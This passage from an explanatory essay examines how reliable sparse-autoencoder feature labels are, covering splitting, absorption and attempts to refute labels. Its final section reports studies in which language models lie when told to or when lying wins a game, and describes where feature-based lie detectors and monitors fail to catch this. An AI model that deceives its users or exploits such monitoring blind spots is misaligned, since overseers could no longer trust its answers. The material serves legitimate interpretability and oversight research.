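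Each of these patterns would have made a convincing label. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators agreed that 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons had a pattern, compared with only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. They also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets for randomly chosen directions.

Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not that direction represents a concept in the model. Each collection also covers only a small part of the language, so the sentences at the extreme differ between collections.

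Sparse autoencoders have not removed this problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), versions with random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The paper also tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that training has found a unit the model uses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices in the labelling process.

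### Splitting and absorption

The set of features that an autoencoder learns is called its dictionary. Grindrod mentions one early dictionary with 4,096 features and a later one with 34 million. As a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which researchers call splitting. A small dictionary might have features for circles, squares, red, blue and green, so that a blue square activates two. A larger one might have six features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square", so that a blue square has to activate only one. Anyone who wants to detect blue things then has to find and combine two features.

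Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains but stops firing on some of its cases. Suppose a text about algebra produces activations with one part for mathematics in general and an equally strong part for algebra. If each part has its own feature and both fire at 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single algebra feature could point halfway between the two directions and fire at about 1.41, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a mathematics feature that does not fire on algebra. A label such as "mathematics", based on calculus and geometry, would not show that the feature misses algebra.

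What the mathematics feature leaves out depends on which other features are in the dictionary. Grindrod gives the example of a feature for women's names that leaves out "Lily" because that name has its own feature. The omission of algebra has little to do with typicality, since algebra is a typical part of mathematics.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) say that in a proper hierarchy, a broad feature should be active whenever a narrower feature under it is, and usually at least as strongly. Whenever "tennis racket" is active, for example, "tennis" should be active too. They distinguish hard absorption, in which the broad feature stops activating, from soft absorption, in which it weakens as the narrow feature gets stronger. Both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies in autoencoders trained on images.

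Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to fire when they should. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The average feature fired on 92 to 94 per cent of the new passages in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, but on only 85 to 87 per cent in dictionaries of a million.

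Bad imitations do not explain the failures. People who did not know where the passages came from rated 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that had activated it.

Most features did well on this test, but the test was fairly easy. Ten of the 15 passages were the feature's strongest examples, so the imitations were mostly typical cases too. The researchers also had to exclude rare features and those that depended on longer passages, which left only 21 per cent of the features in the largest dictionaries.

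Even a good label may apply only to one dictionary. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies in which repeating the training produced a different dictionary. It also mentions concepts that models represent as a cycle, such as the days of the week. If the days lie on a circle, no single direction can separate them all and keep their cyclic order, because the last day leads back to the first. Several features are needed, each covering part of the circle.

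### Trying to refute a label

Standard scoring can miss this kind of failure. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 messages are deceptive, and a feature labelled "deception" fires on 400 of them and on 20 honest ones. As a detector of deception, the feature has a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 40 per cent. Suppose the label is then tested on 50 messages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. About 48 of the first 50 are deceptive, and hardly any of the second 50 are, because deception is rare. Predictions based on the label are therefore correct for about 97 of the 100 messages, although the feature misses 600 of the 1,000 deceptive messages.

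*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses harder examples, in which the feature does not fire but a similar one does. If a neighbouring feature fires on the deceptive messages that this one misses, these examples will expose the problem. If all 50 messages on which the feature does not fire were deceptive, the score would fall from 97 to about 48. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, requires any label that describes meaning to distinguish the feature from its neighbours.

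In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tested labels against sentences that were similar to a feature's examples but did not activate it. They found that labels tend to be too broad. They instead propose a label with several components, which a program refines step by step. This format could describe a polythetic category better than a single phrase.

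*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two cases in which revision improved a feature's label. One feature had a label about web development, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature responded to the programming language Dart. Another had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

The most thorough attempt at refutation concerns reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first explain why a sparse autoencoder might capture a superficial cue instead of the reasoning. Reasoning varies in form, but written reasoning often contains stock words such as "wait". Suppose such a cue has a strength of 1 in one direction, and the rest of the reasoning has the same combined strength spread over 100 other directions, with 0.1 in each. If all these directions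 are at right angles, the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, reduces every activation by λ/2. When λ is 0.4, the cue's activation falls to 0.8 and the other 100 fall to zero.

The researchers then took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of these features became more active when a few of the words that most activated them were inserted into ordinary text, although some increases were small. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model spent up to ten rounds looking for ordinary text that strongly activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that barely activated it. It found counterexamples for all 248.

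This is good evidence against labeling any of these features "reasoning", but the test can be passed only by a defining feature, one that responds to reasoning in any wording and to nothing that merely sounds like it. If reasoning is polythetic, any single cue will eventually fail, even a useful one. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features.

### Useful cues and sets of features

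A feature can be informative about a category without defining it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes earlier work in which mentions of surprise or shock predicted that people would engage with a news story, and mentions of food safety problems predicted a low restaurant rating. Food safety problems don't define a bad restaurant, since many bad restaurants have clean kitchens but terrible food. The label is still helpful if people read it as one cue among several.

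There is also evidence that some labelled features affect what a model does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) objects that labels based on examples describe only when a feature fires. Liu and Deng looked for features that promote a coherent group of words, and about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria. When they switched off features of this kind in two models, the score of the associated word usually changed much more than when they switched off a comparable feature. The figure of a quarter depends on the cut-offs they chose, and other features may be useful in ways that no word describes.

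Several features together can pick out some concepts that no single feature can. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and prove when features can pick it out. One feature is enough if a flat boundary can separate the concept's members from everything else, as in the railway's three-out-of-four rule. No single feature can pick out Shepard's Type II category, which consists of black squares and white triangles, but two can if both have to fire. One responds to everything except black triangles, and the other to everything except white squares.

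If some non-members lie between the members, requiring every feature in a set to fire can't pick out the category, but adding up the features or accepting any one of them might work. These proofs also assume that someone can choose the features freely, and training may not find the right ones. Still, they show that sparse autoencoders can, in principle, capture a category that has no defining feature.

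### Are features the parts of meanings?

Philosophers disagree about whether a word's meaning has parts. Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words with similar meanings as nearby points. Sparse autoencoders suggest instead that the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader.

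Jerry Fodor defended a theory of this kind in the 1960s and later became one of its best-known critics. He argued that hardly any word apart from "bachelor" and "vixen" has a successful definition, and that children show little sign of learning the supposed parts first. He also asked what remains of "red" after subtracting "coloured". Whatever remains must already pick out red things, all of which are coloured, so "coloured" seems to add nothing.

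Grindrod thinks internal features could answer some of this. A feature can contribute to a meaning to a greater or lesser degree, so a word's features could resemble a weighted prototype more than a definition. Perhaps definitions failed because philosophers expected every part to be either present or absent. But it is hard to say what a word would mean if its "royal" feature were at half its usual strength.

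He nevertheless rejects the argument that features must be parts of meanings because they add up to the model's activations. Someone could print each English word on a sheet, cut the sheets into ten columns, and rebuild many words from shared columns without learning anything about what the words mean. Among the features active for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, he finds that one for "grow" supplies most of the meaning, while the others concern the "-ing" ending, the first person and verbs involving the body. He concludes that features are meaningful units alongside words, in the same network of similarities, and that holism remains tenable.

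His evidence is limited, since "growing" is a single, deliberately simple example, and his wider survey relies on automatic labels that may be wrong. Absorption gives holists some support, because what the mathematics feature covers depends on whether algebra has its own feature. But this dependence is a property of the autoencoder's dictionary, and the language model itself may organize mathematics differently.

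Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a problem that is more urgent for an overseer. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system has that content as a goal or only as a belief. Even a feature that perfectly tracks the concept of deception could fire while a model summarizes a novel about a fraudster or warns someone about a scam.

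### Detecting deception

In a typical lie, someone says something false, knows it is false and wants to mislead. A person can also mislead with a true but selective answer, or say something false without caring whether it is true. These cases lack some of the typical features, and people may disagree about whether they count as deception.

Deception is probably easiest to detect in a model that has been told to lie. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a small set of features that were active under one kind of instruction and nearly inactive under the other. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game in which lying about one's faction helped a player win, and all 38 models tested lied. Features with automatic labels about deception seldom fired during these lies. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would be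 expected if the labels came from obvious examples of deception.

The information may still be in the activations. In a separate insider-trading scenario, *The Secret Agenda* found that unlabelled activations, taken together, distinguished groups of cases. An overseer who watched only the features labelled "deception" would have missed this difference.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector that combines 1,598 features whose labels contain words such as "lie" or "deceit". The detector adds up these features with learned weights, much as a prototype model would. It caught most of the lies in its test data while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of honest answers. To catch more than 99 per cent of the lies, it had to flag over 10 per cent of honest answers.

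Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 answers are lies. At the stricter setting, the detector raises about 99 false alarms and catches more than half the lies. At the more sensitive setting, it catches at least 990 lies but raises more than 9,900 false alarms, about ten for every lie. The better setting therefore depends partly on how many answers people have time to check.

Using internal features may not improve lie detection much. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detectors based on sparse features with detectors based on the model's original activations, across several types of lie. The sparse features generally did about as well or slightly worse, although they helped in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm. Sparse features may still be easier for people to inspect, but only if their labels are right.

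An overall detection rate can also hide poor performance on atypical cases. A detector might catch 95 per cent of typical lies but only 20 per cent of atypical ones. If 900 of the 1,000 lies in a test are typical, it catches 875 and looks fairly reliable. If only half the lies in actual use are typical, the same detector catches 575 out of 1,000. An overseer could anticipate this drop if the developers reported a separate rate for each type of lie.
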